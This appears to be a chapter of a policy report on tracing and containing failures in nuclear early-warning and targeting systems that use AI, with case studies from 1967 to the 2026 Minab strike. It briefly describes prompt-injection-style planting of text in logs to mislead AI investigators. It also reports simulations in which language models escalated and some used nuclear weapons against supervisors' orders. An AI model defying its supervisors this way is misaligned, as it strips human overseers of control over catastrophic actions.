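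Secret compartments and missing logs have much the same effect as the incomplete traces that Chen and colleagues tested. When their investigator had the components' outputs and a description of the system but not the components' inputs, its step-level accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. An engineer would face a similar problem if cleared to see the fusion model's log but not the intercepted messages behind an intelligence report. Someone inside the compartment could remove the report, run the case again and disclose only whether the warning disappeared. This would show whether the report mattered without revealing its contents, but the engineer would have to trust a test that nobody outside the compartment could check.

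Failures are harder to trace when the AI systems come from several vendors. Each vendor may log different things in a different format, and one that supplies its model over a network may withhold the model's instructions or internal reasoning. It may also retire the version that was running when the failure occurred, making a faithful replay impossible. A contract can require the vendor to preserve old versions and record full inputs, but only if the buyer asks for this before the failure.

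The benchmarks do not account for false or altered logs. Richard and colleagues treat manipulation by an adversary as a normal condition of command and control. An intruder could delete an entry, or add one that makes a working component look faulty. Copying each entry to separate storage as soon as it appears would reveal later changes, but not entries that were false when first written. Because an AI investigator reads the log as text, an enemy could also plant sentences there to steer its conclusion. Changing only an agent's written reasoning has been enough to mislead AI judges.

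An enemy might also feed the software convincing false data without altering the software itself. Every model could then respond correctly to what it received, and the cause would not be on the list of components. ASCon always selects the agent it scores as most likely to be at fault, so in that case it would select one that was working correctly.

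## Operating safely while the cause is unknown

An investigator can spend weeks on a log, but the people running a command network have only minutes to decide how to respond when part of it, such as a radar, malfunctions. They first need to know whether the part has broken down or someone is interfering with it. If it has broken down, they can work around it and look for the cause later. Interference may be the start of an attack, in which case what happens next matters more than the loss of the radar.

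### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 the Sun gave off a burst of radio noise. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, calls it the largest on record for the twentieth century. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* reports that the burst disrupted all three sites of the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire. The radars worked at 440 megahertz, well inside the range of the burst. Using the Sun's position that day, Knipp and colleagues calculated that the Sun was in view of all three sites and that the Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it.

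Nobody had observed a burst that strong before, and it looked like jamming, which means broadcasting radio noise to blind a receiver. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war, and war was approaching in the Middle East. NORAD had accepted a major radar upgrade as fully operational only eight days earlier, so the new equipment might also have been at fault. SAC got bombers ready to take off.

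The explanation came from the Air Force weather service's small solar forecasting centre, whose work had nothing to do with missiles. The service had opened the centre in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and later moved it into NORAD's headquarters at Cheyenne Mountain, where its staff routinely briefed NORAD. On 23 May, Colonel C. K. Anderson's forecasters used reports from solar observatories to persuade senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause, and the bombers stayed on the ground.

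The storm is very well documented, but the alert is not. Unclassified Air Force documents refer to a "near incident" without describing it, so Knipp and colleagues relied on people who were present or analysed the event afterwards, and on tributes published after Anderson's death in 2015. EARTH Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* reports that no detailed record exists of what each bomber base did, but that some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway.

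Officers could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that each radar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, that an enemy jams all three on 1 day in 100,000, and that a solar burst strong enough to disrupt them all arrives on 1 day in 3,000. Three separate breakdowns on the same day would then be a one-in-a-billion event. An officer who considers only breakdowns and jamming will find jamming 10,000 times as likely. An officer who also considers solar bursts will find a burst about 33 times as likely as jamming. If an observatory reports that a huge burst is in progress, that ratio rises to 100,000, unless the enemy was waiting for a storm to hide the jamming. The first comparison resembles the one SAC made in 1961, when nobody had considered that the backup lines might share a weak point.

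Solar interference can create false radar targets as well as hide real ones. Knipp and colleagues quote an Air Force history for 15 July 2002, when a radar site feeding NORAD confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds" around the time of a solar flare. By then the Air Force had a space weather centre that warned of such events, so officers had an innocent explanation to check.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

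On 23 October 2010, a squadron's launch control centres at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with its 50 Minuteman III missiles. The missiles made up one ninth of the US land-based nuclear missile force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

Five underground centres oversaw the squadron and regularly sent each missile an electronic query about its condition. That morning the queries fell out of step and blocked one another. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. He told the American Forces Press Service that one centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn", and the crews received information they could not verify.

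The crews took about 45 minutes to find the problem. General Frank Klotz explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that normal monitoring of all 50 missiles returned when the crews isolated one centre and shut it down. This was strong evidence of the fault's location, but not its cause. A check found no damage and no evidence of sabotage. Investigators came to suspect a circuit board, and DefenceTalk reports that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. Four days after the outage, engineers were still trying to replicate the fault. The spokesman said in the Associated Press' *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*, "It could be the part, it could be the way it was installed".

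Accounts differ on how serious the outage was. Voice of America reported in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that Pentagon officials insisted the Air Force never lost command and control and that crews could still carry out their mission. The journalist Marc Ambinder, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), wrote that the crews could no longer communicate with the missiles and that the outage also affected built-in security systems. Both accounts could be true if the crews still had another route for a launch order. Early reports blamed a power failure, which does not fit the Air Force's later explanation.

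In 1967 officers needed information from outside the network to recognise a malfunction, because the radars could not show where the noise came from. Crews found the 2010 fault from within the network by removing one part and watching the rest recover.

### What each mistake costs

If officers mistake a malfunction for an attack, they raise the alert, and the other side may see bombers moving without knowing why. The officers may also shut down healthy channels to keep out a nonexistent intruder. If they mistake an attack for a malfunction, they replace a working part and keep trusting data that somebody else controls. If the jamming had been real in 1967, dismissing it would have left the northern radars unable to detect approaching missiles.

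How sure they need to be depends on what they are about to do. Let q be the probability that the failure is hostile. Let F be the cost of a precaution if the failure turns out to be innocent, and M the loss that the precaution prevents if it is hostile. The precaution is worth taking when:

qM > (1 − q)F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

Officers should act once q, the probability of hostile action, passes F/(F + M), where F is the harm from acting on a mistaken warning and M is the harm from failing to act on a real one. Telephoning the radar sites or staffing a backup does little harm even if the warning is mistaken. If M is 99 times F, officers should do it once q passes 1%. If the two are equal, which might be a fair guess for sending bombers to the runway, the threshold is 50%. A missile launch on a mistaken warning would start a nuclear war, and if F is 1,000 times M, the threshold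 is 99.9%. Nobody can measure q in a crisis, and people will disagree about F, but the formula still helps put actions in order. It shows that low-risk, reversible steps need hardly any diagnosis.

A step may be harder to reverse than it looks. Knipp and colleagues argue that if the bombers had taken off in May 1967, the storm might have made it impossible to recall them by radio, and that crews had been trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. The second claim is doubtful because under SAC's positive control procedure, which dated from the late 1950s, bombers that took off on a warning were supposed to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Bombers that lost radio contact should therefore have turned back. But a mass take-off would still have been provocative, and Soviet observers could not have known which procedure the crews were following.

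### Three causes with the same symptoms

An AI component makes the cause of a malfunction harder to identify, because causes as different as corrupted data, drift and deliberate interference can produce the same wrong output. Corrupted data has been damaged in storage or transmission. Drift is a gradual change in the sensor or the world that leaves the inputs unlike the examples the model learned from. Deliberate interference means that someone has altered the inputs, the model or its instructions.

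Any of these could lead the detection model in the example chain to score a gas fire at 0.55 for "plume" instead of 0.45. Conventional software often rejects a damaged message because the message breaks a fixed format. A model returns a label and a score for almost any image, and neither reveals what was wrong with it. Engineers have to look for evidence elsewhere:

| Evidence | Corrupted data | Drift | Interference |
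|---|---|---|---|
| How the errors began | Usually suddenly | Gradually, though alerts may start suddenly when a score crosses a threshold | Either way |
| Stored model compared with a signed original | Differs if the model itself has suffered damage | Matches | Differs, or matches if someone altered only the inputs |
| Old test images run again | Answers change if the model has suffered damage | Same answers as before | Either result |
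| Report from a different kind of sensor | Usually disagrees | Usually disagrees | Disagrees, unless someone has altered both |

The interference column includes nearly every result in the other two columns, and an intruder has good reason to imitate an ordinary fault. When a file has changed, engineers cannot tell from the change alone whether a failing disk or a person caused it. The checks are better for ruling out components than for proving intent. For example, if the stored model matches its original and still gives the same answers to the old images, engineers can turn to the incoming data and the memory.

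These checks may take hours, and the warning centre has to keep operating in the meantime. It therefore needs a response that is reasonable whichever of the three causes proves correct.

### Keep going, isolate, switch or stop

A force has four broad choices when a component behaves strangely and nobody knows why.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs | What would justify returning to normal |
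|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, with warnings attached | Full coverage | Users may ignore the warning, or distrust sound reports | Error rate back at its baseline, with a plausible reason for the change |
| Isolate the component | Everything downstream of it | That component's function | The component handles recorded cases and live data correctly while disconnected from users |
| Switch to a simpler backup | Basic warning | Accuracy, detail and perhaps speed | The same evidence, plus no unexplained disagreement with the backup |
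| Stop | Users, from any wrong output | The whole function | New tests of the assembled system |

A warning works best if it is specific, such as "Plume scores near gas fields unreliable since 01:30", so that the duty officer knows which alerts to doubt. A general notice that AI output may contain errors would appear on every summary, and officers would soon stop reading it. The warning should also reach the officer's screen without passing through the language model, which may omit it, as it omitted "probable". Continuing to operate makes sense only if the officer has another source to check against, because otherwise the officer can't resolve the doubt that the warning raises.

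Isolation worked in Wyoming because the other launch control centres could monitor the missiles without the faulty one. AI components may depend on one another more subtly. If engineers cut off a stream of allied reports that the fusion model has always received, the model may treat the missing reports as evidence that the allies have detected nothing, and lower its estimate of the probability of a real attack. Testers therefore need to run the network with parts missing before a real malfunction forces operators to do so. They cannot try every combination, but they can test the removals that officers are most likely to order.

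Stopping a train or a factory robot makes it safe, but stopping a missile-warning network does not, because a warning centre that isn't working will miss an attack. Some of the network's functions can still be stopped safely. If the options tool malfunctions, officers can use plans that people prepared earlier, and they lose some convenience and a little time. But if nobody can process the infrared data, the United States must wait for radar, and can lose about half the warning time for an intercontinental attack.

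### Backups that share the fault

Switching to a backup helps only if the backup lacks the fault. Before anyone knows the cause, officers can judge this only by what the two systems have in common. Suppose engineers suspect the fusion model and think there is a 50% chance that the flaw is in the model itself, 30% that it is in the incoming data, 10% that it is a false entry in memory, and 10% that the computer is faulty. The chance that the switch removes the problem depends on the type of backup:

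- An identical copy on another computer, with the current memory copied across: 10%
- An identical copy with its memory restored from before the trouble began: 20%
- A different model with its own memory but the same inputs: 70%
- A simple fixed program with its own sensor feed: 100%, if the program has no fault of its own

The identical copy would be the easiest to maintain, and it would be ready at once because it already holds the latest picture. But because it copies everything, it also holds the false entry.

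An identical spare may be enough when a circuit board wears out, but not when a model's parameters are flawed, because the spare has the same flaw. NORAD's switch to a backup computer on 6 June 1980 could work before anyone had identified the faulty chip because the backup had so little in common with the main computer.

Simple backups lose their value if nobody maintains them. Crews forget how to read them, and budget officers question paying for two systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Chris Adams of Northrop Grumman compared the modernisation of NC3 to grabbing the next ring on a playground before letting go of the last one. That comparison suits a one-time replacement, but an AI component's faults may appear years after installation, so the force would have to keep the old system indefinitely or build a new simple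 one to take its place.

### Disconnecting without losing the evidence

Shutting down or disconnecting a component can erase the best evidence of what went wrong. A computer loses its working memory when it is switched off, and an agent may hold its current plan and recent messages only there. If the fault lies in how components interact, disconnecting them removes the fault. For example, the fusion model and detection model that kept raising each other's estimates would both pass every test if tested separately.

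Physical equipment presents a similar problem. Technicians can test a circuit board after removing it, but removing it may disturb the connection that would have shown whether the installation was at fault.

It is better to save the component's memory, inputs, settings and version numbers before blocking its outputs. During a missile warning, even two minutes for copying may be too long, so the network should save this information continuously. Once the outputs are blocked, engineers can leave the component running on live data and send its answers to a log that no officer uses, a method known as shadow running. This preserves some of the original conditions, but it breaks any feedback loop that depended on the blocked outputs. If investigators suspect an intruder, they may have to disconnect the component fully and accept the loss of evidence.

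Shadow running also gives engineers evidence for deciding when to restore service. If a fault appears at random, once every T days on average, and a repair has done nothing, the chance of going 3T days without an error is about 5% (e⁻³). In 1980 NORAD's false counts appeared three times in nine days, or about every four and a half days. By this standard, engineers would have wanted roughly two weeks without an error before trusting a repair. The calculation doesn't apply to a fault that needs a rare trigger, such as a solar burst or a crisis. Such a fault could stay hidden for years, so engineers should also try to recreate the conditions of the original failure.

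A force can restore service without knowing what caused the malfunction if it has removed the suspected part, tested what remains and kept a way to detect a recurrence. It needs much better evidence to put the suspected part back.

### Launch on warning

All these measures take time, and the time available depends partly on nuclear policy. Under a launch-on-warning posture, a state launches its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warheads arrive. The alternative is for the state to absorb the attack and then retaliate, which strategists call riding it out.

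If satellites detect missiles 30 minutes before impact, officers need eight minutes to assess the warning, and land-based missiles take five minutes to launch after the order, the president has 17 minutes to decide. If the missiles come from a submarine 12 minutes away, assessment and launch alone take a minute longer than the flight. A president who is willing to wait for detonations before ordering a launch does not have this deadline. Waiting is also the most reliable test for a false warning, because if the missiles are imaginary, the time of impact passes and nothing happens, even if nobody has found the fault yet.

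The main argument for launch on warning is that an attack could destroy missiles in their silos, so an enemy might hope to disarm a state that always waited. Submarines at sea weaken this argument for the United States, since an enemy that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation. An attack might also kill the leaders or cut the links that carry their orders. Riding out an attack therefore requires a command network that would survive it, which is expensive.

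US policy has tried to keep open both launching on warning and waiting for confirmation of an attack. In 1981 President Reagan directed US forces not to rely on launching weapons irrevocably on warning, but to be ready to launch bombers, which can turn back. In 1997 a US official said that the policy was to confirm an attack by detonations before retaliating, but acknowledged that the country could technically launch sooner. China seems to be shifting towards launch on warning, according to a Pentagon report from December 2025. This would make Chinese leaders more dependent on new sensors and software with a short operating record.

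States can also gain time by taking weapons off high alert. India has promoted this at the United Nations since 1998 through a yearly resolution on reducing nuclear danger, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. If missiles need hours of preparation, a false warning cannot trigger a launch within minutes. In a crisis, however, one side may start preparing its missiles as a precaution, and the other may see this as preparation for an attack.

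### Promises of human control

Most governments that have addressed AI in nuclear command have promised to keep a human in control, but their promises differ in scope. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The commitment that Presidents Biden and Xi made on 16 November 2024 covered only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 wording may also cover missile warnings and intelligence summaries, which inform that decision, but the three governments did not list the actions they considered critical.

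US law is more specific about functions. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. This statement of policy does not ban AI from those functions, and it does not mention early warning.

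In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urged nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems would never "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Britain and France did so even though it quotes their own pledge with approval. All the nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

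The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. At that session in October, India endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At a conference in December, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned specifically about AI in early warning, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the limits of the UN's approach to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

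Suppose the example chain reports two missiles that do not exist, the duty officer calls a conference, and a president who believes the report orders a launch. Humans would have made every decision, so the launch would not break the pledge of November 2024. The experiments on automation bias suggest that those humans would not reliably have caught the error. None of these commitments requires a state to show its leaders the uncertainty behind a summary, keep a backup that works without AI, or set a minimum time for a decision.

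Other states cannot check whether a country is keeping its promise of human control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with AI, for which no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes in advance. An inspection of a warning centre might confirm that an officer has a button to press, but it would reveal much less about whether the officer had good grounds for pressing it.

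### Excluding AI or limiting its use

Some of the gaps would close if states kept AI out of specified functions. The case for exclusion is strongest in early warning, because testers cannot show how a learned model would behave in a large nuclear attack, and if it fails, engineers are unlikely to find the cause before the president has to decide. Within a force, excluding a model is also easier to enforce than limiting how much officers rely on it, because an auditor can look for the software but cannot easily measure reliance.

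For tools that recommend responses, Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one set escalated, sometimes in sudden and hard-to-predict ways. In a later set of 12 models, some used nuclear weapons against their supervisor's orders. The models are now old, and a simulated leader has more freedom than a tool that recommends options, so the results are weak evidence about how often a current tool would give dangerous advice. But they do suggest that a state should not add such a tool just because it performs well on routine cases.

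Supporters of limited use can reply that older technology has a poor record too. No learned model contributed to the false alerts of 1980, the 1967 alert or the outage in Wyoming. In 1967 the warning system needed more information, and fortunately a few forecasters who could provide it worked in the same building. Software could now compare every radar disturbance with solar observations and alert the officer within seconds when the Sun is in line with the Greenland radar, which would be a reason to doubt the alarm. Its most dangerous mistake would be to attribute real jamming to the Sun, so the officer would still have to call the observatory.

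General Cotton favoured limited use of AI, but in 2024 he called for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decisions. In doing so, he effectively admitted that nobody yet knows where the limits should be. He also welcomed AI as a way to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively, which would create more connections through which a fault can spread.

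A workable rule is to allow AI in the warning system only where officers could disconnect it at any moment and still receive the warning. Equipment monitoring, maintenance forecasts and the solar check would pass. A fusion model that stands between every sensor and the officer would fail, unless the officer also had direct feeds and practised using them. This rule is less restrictive than excluding AI entirely, and a force can test it by switching the AI off during an exercise. It works less well for AI outside the warning system, because disconnecting a model that writes intelligence reports does not remove the influence of a report that everyone in the conference has already read.

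## Investigating a failure after the event

After an emergency, investigators have months to find out what a duty officer had to guess in minutes. They still can't examine everything, and their idea of what causes accidents affects where they look first. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

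### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that events follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in. Tightly coupled systems need central control because a small mishap can soon become a disaster, but complex systems need decisions from the people on the spot, who understand the equipment. Ding explains that the theory treats accidents in such systems as unavoidable because these two needs conflict. The example chain has both properties, since it runs in seconds and contains the loop in which two models raise each other's estimates.

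Scott Sagan applied these ideas to accidents in nuclear command in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Ding illustrates the theory with the NORAD false alarm of November 1979, in which test data supposedly reached the live computers just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. The example is weaker than it looks, because Defense Secretary Brown wrote in his memo that the satellites and their links were working normally.

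High-reliability theory comes from studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines. These organisations defer to experienced operators, learn from small failures and move authority between headquarters and the front line as the situation requires. Investigators who use this theory ask about training, staffing and whether anyone felt able to object. Ding cautions that many of the operations studied, such as non-combat flying, kept other goals from competing with safety. A missile-warning centre can't do that, because it must also never miss an attack.

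Ding's own account, software development lifecycle theory, traces accidents to decisions made years before a system enters service. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and operators try it only near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways: displays confuse their users, developers never learn how crews will use the equipment, and known defects remain because they are too expensive to fix. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage.

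| Theory | Whose decisions the inquiry examines | When they were made | What it expects to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The force operating the system | During design and in service | A new and unexpected interaction between parts |
| High reliability | The force operating the system | In service, including training | A mistake that the crew failed to contain |
| Software development lifecycle | Contractors and procurement officials | Often a decade or more earlier | A predictable problem that nobody fixed |

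### Evidence for the software theory

A failure in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates Ding's point. A Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's software tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

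Ding then examines four cases in more detail. On the Vincennes, the combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display had no indicator of how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with an earlier version of the system, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.

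A rival explanation for the crew's mistake is that the system may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. This looks like a normal accident, but Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen the risk and built in an alert for changed numbers. That criticism is fair, but it also shows how easily the theory can accommodate contrary evidence, since an investigator can redescribe almost any surprising interaction as a missing feature.

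The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and a backup mode that let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. The captain was used to running the system in backup mode, partly because some of its automated functions were hard to understand. This workaround removed built-in safeguards, although high-reliability theorists usually regard workarounds by experienced people as a source of safety. Their theory still explains part of the accident, because the crew were short of sleep and undertrained on the system.

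The fourth case went well. In August 2021 the US Air Force planned the Kabul airlift with software from Kessel Run, its development unit. Kessel Run works in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the tool began to fail under the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and doubts that continuous updating without fixed requirements would suit nuclear command and control.

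Most American military software of the period was built using the waterfall model, including software that never contributed to an accident. Finding that model behind three accidents therefore doesn't show that it made them more likely. Kabul also differed from the other cases in much more than its software. Ding's best evidence is what people said before the accidents. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) criticised the testing of the Vincennes's combat system in a report published three weeks after the shootdown. Its staff had finished their interviews four months before the shootdown, so hindsight can't have shaped what they heard.

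### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot was involved in three incidents with friendly aircraft in less than two weeks. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By Ding's count, these were 3 of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

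Normal accident theory best explains the loss of the F/A-18. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track" that resembled a ballistic missile. Each radar might have behaved properly when tested alone. But ghost tracks played no part in the other two incidents.

The Tornado crew died partly because of a known fault. The Patriot's equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed badly in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the problem. Testers had also found that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, and pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. All of this fits Ding's theory, as does the history of an Army research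 project on the shootings. The project set out to study how alert the operators were, but its researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of the Patriot's development and warned against putting too much blame on the crews.

High-reliability theorists can point out that the crews were inexperienced and relied too much on the automatic output. The task force recommended giving crews more control. Ding doubts that experience would have helped much, because a crew had about a minute to decide and poor information for overruling the machine. But trainers had never told the crews that the system could mistake an aircraft for a radar-seeking missile. A crew that knew this might have held its fire, and adding a warning to a training course is much quicker than redesigning the software. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) reports that the official inquiry into the Tornado's loss found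 faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

Investigators can compare the explanations by asking what each repair would have prevented. Better identification equipment would probably have saved the Tornado crew but might not have removed the ghost track. Moving the radars further apart might have saved the F/A-18 pilot, but not the Tornado crew. All three incidents involved the same weapon in the same fortnight, but investigators who therefore looked for a single cause would have missed at least one necessary repair.

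### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The public explanation of the strike has changed several times.

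Suspicion fell first on AI. Officials confirmed to Klare (2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*) that American forces were using the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. TRT World quoted the geographer Craig Jones, who thought AI might have mistaken the school for a military target. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

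Outdated intelligence was already emerging as another explanation. CNN's sources blamed it for the strike, in a story KSL carried as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. On 11 March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A week later, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argued in more detail that people were at fault. The military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list analysts had built up over decades. Analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought an AI system probably would not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

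This is a good argument about where the wrong label came from. It is weaker on why nobody corrected it, because people may have checked the label less carefully if they expected the software to check it.

*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a late-June Bloomberg article republished by the Los Angeles Times, describes what investigators found. In 2019 an analyst had used a digital intelligence tool to record changes at the site. The tool was not connected to the official database that planners use to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

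On 7 July CNN reported that the targeting systems had also carried warnings that some records were old and needed checking. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays three unnamed sources' account that commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified.

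Bloomberg published a longer reconstruction in September, based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* lists the failures Bloomberg described: old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The civilian-protection team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Some personnel had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to The New Indian Express. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it.

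Both accounts of Maven could be true. If the Pentagon never asked for software that checks the age of its intelligence, Maven met its specification while its users relied on a check it did not perform. Investigators would need the contract, the training material and a record of what users saw on their screens to settle this.

### Official findings and unnamed sources

Fox News reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. The investigator submitted a report in April. In mid-October, officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not published it by early December.

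The draft House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The committee might not receive it soon, because the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing, although other officials say it has been nearly complete for months.

Without the report, the best-supported parts of the story are those that outsiders can check:

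| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base share one compound | Satellite images |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide them | Satellite images |
| 2018 | A football pitch and play markings are visible | Satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site has changed | Unnamed officials |
| 2020 | Auditors report "long-standing deficiencies" in MIDB | Published government audit |
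| After 2019 | Further reviews leave the target database unchanged | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Commanders set aside warnings about old records | Three unnamed sources |
| 28 February 2026 | A missile hits the school | Video and other public evidence |

American responsibility is nearly established, though the government has not formally accepted it. Reports identify the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump has said old intelligence or an American mistake may be to blame, but has also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments could be AI-generated.

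Several news organisations agree about the 2019 note and the old data, but they may have spoken to some of the same officials. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, like a single detection that reaches the fusion model by three routes. The 25 senators who wrote to Hegseth on 13 July described the reported failures as troubling "if accurate" (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The anonymous accounts also differ. CNN's sources describe commanders who knew that records were out of date, while Bloomberg's describe high confidence in the site's military label at every stage. Both could be right if commanders assumed that a fixed base would still be a base despite its old record, or if the warnings did not reach all the reviewers. If reviewers never saw the warnings, engineers should change the display. A clearer display would do little if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, and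 the force would then need a rule against striking an unverified target.

Accounts of the AI's role also differ. Albergotti describes Anthropic's Claude as scanning and summarising documents within Maven, while Military Times says it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The same Military Times article cites Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. The reporting indicates that the school site was already in the database as a military facility, so the accuracy of Maven's image recognition seems less important here.

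### Testing each suspected cause

For every suspected cause, investigators should ask whether the strike would still have happened if that alone had been different. They can sometimes find out for an AI component by replaying the case, but for people and institutions they have to reason it through, and the answers are less certain.

If the planners had not used Maven, the database would still have listed the compound as an IRGC facility, so the strike might have gone ahead. But without Maven the planners might not have got through more than 1,000 targets in a few days, and they might have left a fixed site with an old record for later. AI could therefore have contributed to the strike without creating the mistake.

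Connecting the 2019 tool to the database would have delivered the analyst's note, but someone would still have had to act on it, and several later reviews changed nothing. If CNN's sources are right, heeding the warnings looks more likely to have prevented the strike, because recent images would have shown the walls and the playground. Updating every record in time was probably impossible. When the Pentagon began updating several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, the most important updates alone took more than a year. Commanders could still have left unverified targets off the first day's list.

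A full civilian-protection team might have caught the error, but its ten members would have had about 100 targets each. Former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That judgement covers many operations and doesn't establish that the team would have stopped this one.

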